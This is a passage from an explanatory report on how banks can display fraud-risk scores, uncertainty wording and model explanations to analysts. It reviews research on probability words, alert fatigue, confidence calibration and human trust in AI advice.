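Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers, partly because an exact figure can suggest more precision than the evidence allows. But different organisations would describe the 02:10 payment in contradictory words. The bank might call it "high risk", because a 40% chance of fraud is 200 times the base rate. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the official scale for US intelligence reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, would call it "about as likely as not".

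Official definitions of "likely" also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three: 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. The US intelligence scale uses 55–80%.

Interpretations vary even more when readers don't have the definition in front of them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing a numerical range beside the words lowered these medians to 24% and 17% respectively, and cut the share of estimates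 outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

In a much larger survey, published in 2014, people again read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and the pattern held in every sample. According to Fordham University, adding numbers to the most extreme words doubled the rate of correct readings.

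*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews have found that each person uses words such as "likely" fairly consistently, but that people differ widely from one another. Colleagues can therefore misunderstand each other for years without noticing. For example, one analyst may always write "likely fraud" for anything above 50%, while the senior colleague who receives the case takes it to mean at least 75%.

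Defining the words in a manual does little to solve this, because readers don't look them up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and randomly assigned them to one of four ways of seeing the official probability range for each word. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each word could mean, and the researchers measured how much that range overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

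| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| In a box that opened under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% |

Only 47% of the people with a link clicked on it, and only 46% of those with the pop-up box said they had used it. Staff would probably be no more likely to open a legend behind a help icon on an alert screen, especially with a queue waiting.

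Training is not a complete answer either. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, yet their interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes. This could matter a lot in fraud work, where an analyst who knows that fraud is rare may read "likely" as a lower probability than the bank intended. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* partly attributes such shifts to how common people think an event is. A more recent study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, also starts from evidence that context changes how people read "likely".

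Wording can also change a decision when the probability stays the same. In an experiment cited by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" of it being effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group gave the two phrases the same numerical value. Similarly, an analyst might hold a payment with "some possibility of fraud" but release one where fraud is "quite uncertain".

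A bank that wants to keep its labels should therefore print the range every time, as in "medium chance of fraud (30–50%)", and choose ranges that match how people ordinarily use the words. Budescu describes a set of ranges based on how American respondents used the words. Australian and British readers' interpretations fell within those ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges.

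Staff may object to the numbers at first. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts worried that percentages would look scientifically calculated. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their own judgements.

### Why do staff stop responding to alerts?

A clearly worded alert doesn't help if staff have stopped paying attention to alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces this problem to how designers set alarm thresholds. To miss as few dangerous events as possible, designers make the system react to the slightest deviation, so most of its alarms are false. Operators who repeatedly get false alarms lose trust in the system, take longer to respond and respond less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

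Staff could quickly learn to expect nothing from alerts when most of them turn up nothing. In the earlier example, where 24% of alerts were correct, an analyst has a 6% chance of seeing ten false alerts in a row. In money-laundering work, where roughly 5% of investigations end in a report, the chance of ten in a row without a report is 60%. At 18 alerts a day, the pace in the Rwandan plan, an investigator would have nothing to report about two days in five.

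Hospitals have studied the effects of alerts more than banks have. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review for nurses, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four mixed effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes deliberately switched them off.

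Responding to only some alerts can be sensible when a team can't open them all. The real danger is that staff have no good way to choose between alerts that look identical. A likelihood alarm, an idea associated with the psychologist Robert Sorkin, addresses this by replacing the on/off signal with grades that show how likely a real problem is.

Grading alerts could help staff find more fraud without opening more alerts. Of the 1,000 past payments from the example bank's review band, 164 were frauds. Suppose the team has time to open 300 alerts and recognises every fraud it opens. With an on/off alarm, it would pick 300 at random and find about 49 frauds. If the bank instead marked scores of 800 and above as "higher" and the rest as "lower", the team could open only the 300 higher-grade payments and find 108 frauds, more than twice as many.

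The lower grade still contains 56 frauds, about a third of the total, among 700 payments. Staff learn to ignore alerts that are wrong 92 times in 100, and if they ignored the whole grade, they would miss all 56 frauds. Including lower-grade alerts in the random audits described earlier would reduce this risk.

Most of the gain in this example comes from ordering the alerts better. A bank that already sorts its fraud queue by score has that gain, whatever the screen looks like. Grades might add more at a branch counter or in a camera room, where alerts arrive one at a time and staff can't choose from a queue. But the calculation assumes that staff respond to the grades as intended, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

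Banks can also reduce the number of false alerts directly. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of hospital monitoring, points out that the burden of alarms depends on design choices such as the threshold, how long a problem must last before the alarm sounds and how the system filters out bad readings. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of alerts for drivers, notes that an early warning is more likely to be false because the danger may pass. A bank that raised an alert whenever a customer added a new payee would have the same problem, since many of those customers would never send a suspicious payment.

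The hospital review recommends reporting an alarm's success rate along with the two counts used to calculate it and the method used to decide which alarms were true. For the example bank, a line at the top of the queue could read, "Last month, 160 of 659 alerts were fraud, based on customer reports and completed investigations." Staff would then know that a run of false alerts was normal and that some alerts were still real fraud.

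### How should a language model express doubt?

Some alert systems include a short summary written by a language model. The summary can express doubt, and small differences in wording may matter. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared "I'm not sure, but…" with "there is uncertainty, but…". According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the first-person wording reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, while the impersonal wording was less effective. For the 02:10 alert, the better wording would be "I'm not sure, but this may be a stolen login".

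A later pilot suggests that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" can prompt people to check the evidence. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025), Sohn, Hong and Park gave participants quiz answers with a source they could open. Half the answers were wrong, and some of the sources were irrelevant. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer included "I'm not sure", compared with 30% when it didn't. With the phrase, they accepted 50% of answers that had an irrelevant source, down from 60%, but they also accepted fewer answers that had a relevant source (57%, down from 63%). The pilot had only six participants, so it can't establish that the phrase made people more selective.

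Neither result helps if the phrase appears on every alert. An analyst who reads "I'm not sure" 18 times a day will soon stop noticing it, just as operators stop responding to false alarms. The bank would need to base the phrase on a measured probability and print that number beside it.

The level of detail matters too, because a summary may contain claims that are not equally certain, such as the new device, which is a fact in the bank's records, and the stolen login, which is a guess. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail on 192 people recruited online, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them right. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with separate figures for the main claim and each argument for or against it. A third saw each word shaded by its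 uncertainty, and a comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

Word-by-word shading raised agreement with the model to 73%, compared with 67% in the comparison group. The diagram did not change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Both the diagram and the single bar made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

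The researchers suggest that the diagram showed the uncertainty clearly enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a problem in a bank. An analyst who studied a diagram of the model's arguments instead of opening the customer's file would miss the note about the customer's new phone, which might be the most useful fact about the 02:10 payment.

A more basic flaw is that the shading shows the probability the model gave each word, not the probability that the claim is true. If the model gave "stolen" a 70% probability, the screen would show 30% uncertainty, even if most of the remaining 30% went to "compromised", which would mean much the same thing.

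The experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused these effects, because the three displays also looked different and used different methods to calculate uncertainty. The researchers chose this to reflect how such systems work in practice. Because of these differences, a better-designed diagram might not discourage checking.

### Which display should a bank choose?

The evidence favours showing a plain count with the percentage and margin of error beside it. For the 02:10 payment, the screen could say, "Of 100 past payments with similar scores, 40 were fraud and 60 were genuine (40% fraud, margin of error 30–50%)." Showing both counts makes it harder to overlook either the possible fraud or the likely innocent explanation. The system can still sort the queue by raw score without showing that score to the analyst.

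None of the experiments described here recruited bank staff, so every choice in the table remains untested on them by this evidence.

| Display choice | Who took part in the supporting studies |
| --- | --- |
| Show counts as well as percentages | Mostly students and the public, with some doctors |
| Add plain dots when explaining why most alerts are false | Mostly students and the public |
| Print the numerical range beside every verbal label | The public and a university community |
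| Grade alerts by probability | None; the case rests on the arithmetic for the example bank |
| Write "I'm not sure" only when the measured probability is low | Users of language models, for the phrase itself; nobody, for the rule about when to use it |
| Avoid shading individual words | 192 people recruited online |

Coloured bands and sets of possible verdicts have even less evidence to support them, since none of these experiments tested either. A bank that already uses colours could keep them as a quick visual cue, provided it prints the count on the alert itself rather than in a legend.

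## Does showing confidence help people trust the right alerts?

An analyst may read "40 of 100" correctly and still make the same decision they would have made without it. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether showing people a confidence level changes their decisions, and whether it improves them. They recruited members of the public, mostly online, for tasks such as guessing incomes, solving puzzles and playing the part of a loan officer. None of the researchers set out to recruit fraud analysts.

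### Better trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in an American census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case listed eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and showed how many in ten people with each characteristic earned more than that amount. After 20 practice cases, participants worked through 40 more. They gave their own answer, received help from a machine-learning model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. A correct choice earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

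Half the participants also saw a confidence level, stated as the number of times in ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the outcomes. They picked cases evenly from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were much more common than usual. The model was right 75% of the time on this harder mix, and participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

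Participants who saw no confidence level relied on the model about equally in every confidence band. Those who saw one relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, even in groups that had to accept or refuse its answer before seeing it, so their trust was better calibrated. Below 80%, participants behaved much alike whether or not they saw a confidence level, so most of the change came from extra trust in the high-confidence cases.

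But their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers think this was probably because the same cases were hard for both the model and people. When the model's confidence was high, participants had usually already reached the same answer, and when it was low, their own answers were no better than the model's. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a small improvement. The explanation would still apply to a bank.

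Suppose a fraud system judges 100 alerts, 80 with 90% confidence and 20 with 55% confidence. If both figures are well calibrated, the system will be right on about 72 of the 80 alerts and 11 of the 20.

| Who decides | Right on 80 clear alerts | Right on 20 doubtful alerts | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system, on every alert | 72 | 11 | 83 |
| Analysts who have only the system's data, on every alert | 64 | 11 | 75 |
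| The system on clear alerts, the same analysts on doubtful ones | 72 | 11 | 83 |
| The system on clear alerts, analysts with the customer's file on doubtful ones | 72 | 16 | 88 |

Analysts have well-calibrated trust if they follow the system on clear alerts and use their own judgement on doubtful ones. But if they have only the system's data, they do no better than the system on the doubtful ones, and the total stays at 83. The total rises only when they correctly judge some alerts that the system gets wrong.

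Low confidence is also a weaker reason to overrule a system than it sounds. If a system always gives the more probable of two verdicts, its confidence can't fall below 50%. An analyst who overrules every verdict given with 55% confidence will be wrong 55 times in 100. To do better than the system, the analyst needs evidence that the system didn't have.

Extra information doesn't always provide that evidence. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that the model did not use each person's marital status, the most useful of the eight facts. This made no significant difference to how much they trusted the model. A model without that fact was 83% accurate on ordinary cases, compared with 84% for the full model, so knowing it gave people little advantage. For the 02:10 payment, the note about the customer's new phone is far more useful, because it explains one of the things that raised the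 score.

### Doubt has to fall on the wrong cases

A confidence level also has to separate the system's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model places it. The 210 participants, all UK residents, judged the model's moves from the position of the person giving instructions, who usually couldn't see the board. The model got 36% of the moves right.

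Each participant saw one of five versions. Some saw the model's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Others saw those messages with a precise description of the chosen piece added, and two groups also saw a phrase of doubt. For one of these two groups, the researchers used the answer key to place the phrase on about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they placed it wherever the model's measured uncertainty passed a fixed limit, as a real system would have to. The last column below applies the acceptance rates to 36 right moves and 64 wrong ones.

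| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message with description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with doubt placed by the answer key | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with doubt placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% | 68 |

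When doubt appeared only on wrong moves, participants rejected many more of them and still accepted most of the right ones. But in this set, the model's own uncertainty predicted which of its moves were wrong no better than chance. When doubt was added based on that uncertainty, participants rejected more of both the right and wrong moves, and made slightly fewer good decisions than with the description alone.

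Good calibration doesn't guarantee this separation. A system that gave every payment the base rate, as in the earlier example, would be well calibrated but wouldn't help staff choose which alerts to doubt. The puzzle results also suggest that seeing the evidence can help as much as an ideal warning, since participants who could see the board did about as well as those whose warnings came from the answer key.

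A bank that only asks its staff whether they like a confidence display could draw the wrong conclusion about whether it works. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), participants monitored image-recognition models that performed badly. When a model showed low confidence in wrong answers about images it had not learned to classify, participants thought better of how it worked. They also decided faster but performed worse.

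### What else do people go by?

Staff know more about a system than its confidence in the current alert. For example, they may know that the supplier claimed 90% accuracy and that most of last week's alerts were wrong. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared these kinds of information in a study of 1,224 online workers, who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again.

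Each participant had help from a model whose confidence levels were all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%. The researchers told participants the model had been right either 60% or 90% of the time in earlier tests. After 20 predictions, they told participants how many the model had got right (either 11 or 19).

Before that feedback, among people whose model would get 11 right, higher confidence levels raised their estimates of the model's chance of being right by about 7 percentage points. Higher confidence levels did not reliably change how often participants switched from their own answer to the model's. In the paper's supplement, Rechkemmer and Yin attribute about 11% of the variation in those estimates to the confidence level, but only 0.5% of the variation in switching. A higher claimed accuracy raised the estimates by about 3 points and switching by 5.5 points.

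Once participants knew the model's results on the first 20 cases, those results affected their behaviour and reported trust more than the confidence levels did. But 20 cases are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that gets 11 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 74%. In the second half of the experiment, every group's model made the same 20 predictions and got 16 right, so participants who had seen a poor start had less reason to doubt the model than they thought.

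These results may be consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's participants saw confidence levels across the whole range and could compare a 55% case with a 95% case. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each person only the upper or the lower part of the range, so their experiment mainly tests whether people trust a generally confident system more. No known experiment has since repeated their three-way comparison. For a bank, their results suggest that an analyst who remembers a week when the system performed badly may give little weight to a high confidence level on today's alert.

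### Does calibrating the number change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions people made with raw and calibrated probabilities. In one task, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played bank loan officers. They read about a borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the model's estimated chance of repayment and could change their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

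The researchers calibrated the model with isotonic regression, the staircase method described earlier. This cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. Participants' decisions followed the calibrated figures barely more closely than the raw ones.

Calibration may still be worthwhile despite that result. The raw figures in the study were already fairly good, with an average error of less than 9 points, whereas the example bank's scores had an error of 61 points when read as percentages. Replacing "87%" with "40%" is a much bigger change than any these participants saw.

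Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated figures using prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The usual formula is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the probability that people act on, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. The researchers used 0.71 for γ, a value from a survey of Americans. With that value, people would treat a stated 5% as about 11% and a stated 90% as about 79%, while 40% would hardly change. The adjustment works backwards from this. It displays a true 80% as more than 90%, so that it will feel like 80%.

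In both tasks, participants' decisions followed the adjusted figures significantly more closely than figures that were only calibrated. Participants did not report more trust in the model, so this is another case where reliance and reported trust did not change together.

However, the researchers measured only how closely people followed the number, not whether they made better decisions. The adjustment would also be risky in fraud work, where small probabilities matter. It would display a true 5% as about 1.6%. In the earlier cost example, the bank acted on any probability above 4%, so an analyst who compared the displayed figure with that cut-off would release a payment that the bank should stop. The 02:10 payment would still show about 40%, but many other figures would no longer match the share of payments that turn out to be fraudulent.

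### When high confidence is wrong

A misleading confidence level can do more harm than a useless one. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw advice marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice really came from a script that was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. It was still useful, because people in a pilot study got only about 26% right without help.

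In eight puzzles, the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The researchers called these cases "calibrated". In seven others, which they called "miscalibrated", the advice was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The remaining five had medium confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in the calibrated cases and by 2 points in the miscalibrated ones.

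Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts, but the experiment labels each verdict calibrated or miscalibrated. If a fraud system gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and 95 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. The experiment's method would still label the five wrong verdicts miscalibrated because the system gave them high confidence, and no recalibration could remove them. The gap between 20 points and 2 points therefore partly reflects the difference between helpful and misleading cues, so a bank should not expect to gain 18 points by calibrating its scores.

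Miscalibrated cases and high-confidence cases both scored 0.46 on the study's measure of how readily people followed wrong advice, while calibrated cases and low-confidence cases both scored 0.14. The scores match because, in this experiment, a wrong answer given with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition. The calibrated and miscalibrated cases also used different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so difficulty or practice may explain part of the gap between their scores. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future studies randomize the order and base calibration on probabilities.

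The experiment does show that people often followed wrong advice when its confidence was high and ignored right advice when its confidence was low. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence suited the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this more cleanly by keeping the system's accuracy at 70% and changing only the confidence it displayed. In the first experiment, 126 people tried to recognise cities from photographs, choosing from three cities. Each person answered, saw the system's suggestion and confidence level, and answered again.

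| Average displayed confidence | Rate of adopting the system's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An average error of 10 points in either direction removed around 40% of the benefit. People followed more wrong advice when the displayed confidence was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. This is better evidence for calibrating scores than the puzzle study, because the system was equally accurate in all three groups. It doesn't show that displaying confidence is better than hiding it, since every group saw a confidence level.

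Few participants noticed the problem. After a set of practice tasks without feedback, the researchers asked them whether the system's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident system and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

The second experiment, with another 126 people, gave participants much more help during practice. The researchers told them whether the system was over- or underconfident, showed the correct answer after each task and reported the system's overall results. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. The warning reduced over-reliance on the overconfident system, but people also lost trust in its answers, which were still right 70% of the time, and rejected more of the correct ones. Overall, they did not benefit significantly more from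 the system than people without the help.

The different parts of the help were given together, so nobody can tell which one caused the loss of trust. Even so, an analyst who sees a warning such as "this score tends to be too high" still has to work out how much too high. A bank that knows the size of the error can correct the score instead.

### How long does a run of bad advice matter?

Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making a system look more confident than it was sometimes made people's answers more accurate. The experiment did not examine how people react over time as they discover the system's errors.

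Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated system's answer and confidence level. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look them up. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

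For one group, the confidence level was a useful guide throughout. For a second group, it started out the same way, but at questions 11 to 15 the system gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence before returning to normal. The second group bet less on average (about 5 cents, compared with about 7 cents) and judged fewer answers correctly (78%, compared with 89%). Five right answers with low confidence also reduced people's winnings, but did less damage than five wrong answers with high confidence.

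The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Winnings from question 19 on | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
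| 5 | 158 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single bad answer had no clear effect on how much people bet, but people who saw five were still betting less than the unaffected group more than 25 questions later. They bet less even though their ability to judge the system's answers had by then recovered almost to that group's level.

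The researchers use the bets as a measure of trust in the system, which is only partly convincing because participants bet on their own judgement. Somebody certain that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents, so a small bet shows that people felt unsure whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their caution was also reasonable, because only the researchers knew that the bad spell was over.

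A bank could see the same pattern when criminals change their methods. Suppose the system marks a new kind of scam "legitimate" with 98% confidence for a week, until the bank updates the model. Analysts who released those payments may keep checking every payment marked "legitimate" with 98% confidence long after the update. That would take time, although some extra checking would be sensible until the new confidence figures had their own track record.

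### Can people learn to correct a misleading number?

More recent work is more hopeful, at least when people learn the outcome at once. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by a system's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence level. Participants said whether the claim was right and immediately found out. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence level meant. The system was right half the time, and each person played 50 rounds.

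| How displayed confidence related to accuracy | Correct in first 10 rounds | Correct in last 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer | 42% | 69% |

People with overconfident or underconfident systems ended up doing as well as those with a normal one. A reversed scale was much harder to learn. In the later rounds, 44% of that group had still not learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% of each other group. Those who failed began with the same expectations as those who succeeded but changed their minds much more slowly.

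Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that uses the logarithm of the odds:

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here c is the displayed confidence and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that the system is right. The number b stands for general trust in the system, and w for how strongly the person responds to the confidence level. After each round, b changes according to how wrong the person's estimate was:

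new b = old b + α × (g − v)

The value of g is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the person's learning rate. The number w changes in a similar way.

In the group with the overconfident system, b started at about 0.62, which means that a person who sees a confidence level of 50% expects the system to be right about 65% of the time. If this person puts the chance that the system is right at 80% in one round and it is wrong, the error is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. The group's estimated learning rate after wrong answers was 0.46, so b falls by 0.37 to 0.25, and the person now expects a 50% answer to be right about 56% of the time. By the end of the experiment, b had fallen to −1.9, which means that the person expects a 50% answer to be right only 13% of the time. This was a sensible correction, because the overconfident system's 50% answers were almost always wrong.

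The experiment explains how people in the study by Li, Yang and colleagues could miss a 10-point error. They practised without feedback, so they had no value of g to learn from. But the two studies used different tasks and sizes of error, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

### Could fraud staff learn the same way?

At the Rwandan plan's pace of 18 alerts a day, an analyst would handle 50 alerts in under three days. Finding out what happened to them can take weeks, and by then the analyst has seen hundreds of other alerts and may not remember the confidence level on any of the 50. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent.

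Money-laundering investigators are in a worse position. At the rates given earlier, an investigator would have to complete 10,000 investigations to see 50 that law enforcement took up, even if the bank learned of all 50 and told the investigator. At 18 investigations per working day, that would take over two years.

Incomplete feedback can also make an inaccurate confidence figure look accurate. Suppose a screen shows "80% chance of fraud" on 100 payments, of which only 40 are fraudulent, and the analyst blocks them all. Of the 60 honest customers, 20 complain and the other 40 pay some other way. The analyst hears of 20 mistakes and assumes that the other 80 blocks stopped fraud. The 80% figure therefore seems right, and more experience of this kind will strengthen the analyst's belief in it.

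Real alerts would be harder to learn from, even with quick and complete feedback. In the dots experiment, the confidence level was so informative that a perfect player could have been right 97% of the time. An analyst learns far less from the outcome of a single payment scoring 870. Analysts who read that score as 87% would expect about nine frauds in ten such payments and find about four, a gap large enough to notice. But telling 40% from 50% would take around 100 known outcomes at that score. It is better for the bank to pool outcomes from the whole team and correct the displayed figure for everybody than to leave each analyst to discover the error alone.

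Analysts can't learn from pooled figures when evidence in the customer's file should outweigh the number on the screen. They could practise making that judgement on past alerts whose outcomes the bank has audited, seeing the answer after each decision. None of these experiments tested such practice with bank staff. The practice would also take longer than the dots game, which the typical participant finished in about nine minutes. At 20 minutes an alert, 50 practice cases would take nearly 17 hours.

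## What kinds of explanation can accompany a risk score?

A display such as "40 of 100" doesn't show which facts produced the score, so the analyst can't tell whether the note about the customer's new phone matters. An explanation of the score can help. There are at least six kinds, and each lets the analyst check something different. The details in the table are invented.

| Kind of explanation | For the 02:10 payment | What the analyst can check |
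| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered rule or reason code | Over £1,000, from a new device, to a new payee | Whether those facts are right |
| Feature attribution | The new payee and new device raised the score most | Whether the customer's file accounts for either of them |
| Smallest change | From a familiar device, the payment would have gone through | Whether the device really belongs to a stranger |
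| Similar past cases | Ten earlier alerts with the same pattern, four of them fraud | What settled those cases |
| Usual behaviour | Her largest payment in the past 30 days was £310 | Whether she had a reason to pay more |
| Map of linked accounts | Five other customers paid the same payee this week | Whether any of them has reported a fraud |

### Rules and reason codes

A rule needs no separate explanation, because the condition that raised the alert is also the reason for it. The screen can show the condition in full or as a reason code, which is a short standard label such as "R14: new device and payee". The analyst can check the condition against the payment record in seconds.

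The reason given for an alert can be accurate and still be weak evidence of laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* compared its models with simple rules that flagged very large or cross-border transactions. Out of 1.43 million simulated transactions, the rules flagged about 152,000, of which 525 were laundering. An investigator would have found that the stated reason was correct for every alert, but that only about one alert in 290 involved laundering.

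Reason codes can also accompany a machine-learning score. The bank groups the model's measurements under a fixed list of codes and shows the codes that raised the score most. These codes are a shortened form of feature attribution and have the same limits.

### How does feature attribution divide up a score?

Feature attribution compares the payment with a starting value, usually the model's average output, and divides the difference among the facts about the payment. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the general form, which for M facts is

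f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the payment, φ₀ is the starting value and each other φ is the contribution of one fact.

For fraud models, software often does this sum in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean that fraud is less likely than not. To turn log-odds L back into a probability, the formula is p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−L)). Invented contributions for the 02:10 payment might look like this:

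| Fact | Contribution | Running total | Probability so far | Effect on the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | | −6.2 | 0.2% | |
| New payee | +2.0 | −4.2 | 1.5% | × 7.4 |
| New device | +1.7 | −2.5 | 7.6% | × 5.5 |
| Amount of £2,400 | +1.6 | −0.9 | 29% | × 5.0 |
| Sent at 02:10 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 50% | × 2.5 |
| Customer for eight years | −0.4 | −0.4 | 40% | × 0.67 |

Percentage points would be easier to read, but they depend on the order of the rows. The new payee adds about 1 point as the first row and would add 32 points as the last. In log-odds it adds 2.0 in either place. The drawback, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, is that log-odds are further removed from the model's final decision than probabilities are. Few analysts could say what "+1.7" means, so the bank has to translate. Two sentences would do:

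"The score is high mainly because the payee and the device are new to this customer, and the large amount and late hour raised it further. Her eight years with the bank lowered it slightly."

The sentences leave out the starting value, the total and the sizes of the contributions, apart from what "mainly" and "slightly" convey. An analyst who reads four reasons for suspicion and one against could easily conclude that the payment is probably fraudulent, even though the five together come to 40%. The bank should therefore print the probability beside the reasons.

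Leaving out the smaller reasons loses more information. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with a fraud model that used 111 measurements. Professional fraud analysts saw the six largest contributions, with plain descriptions instead of technical names, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. None of the explanations made the analysts significantly more accurate. Six contributions may also be too few to account for a score. In *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering* (Pousette and Rosendal, 2024), a master's thesis using simulated payments, the model had 31 measurements, and it took the top 15 to account for most of its output.

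The starting value is also a choice. Payments in the example bank's review band have an average fraud rate of 16%, or log-odds of about −1.6. If the bank used that average as the starting value, the contributions for the 02:10 payment would add up to only +1.2, and the new payee might contribute almost nothing, because most alerts involve one. An attribution that starts from all payments explains why the bank raised an alert, while one that starts from the review band explains why this alert is riskier than the others in the queue. The second may be more useful to staff who see "new payee" on most alerts.

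### The Shapley formula

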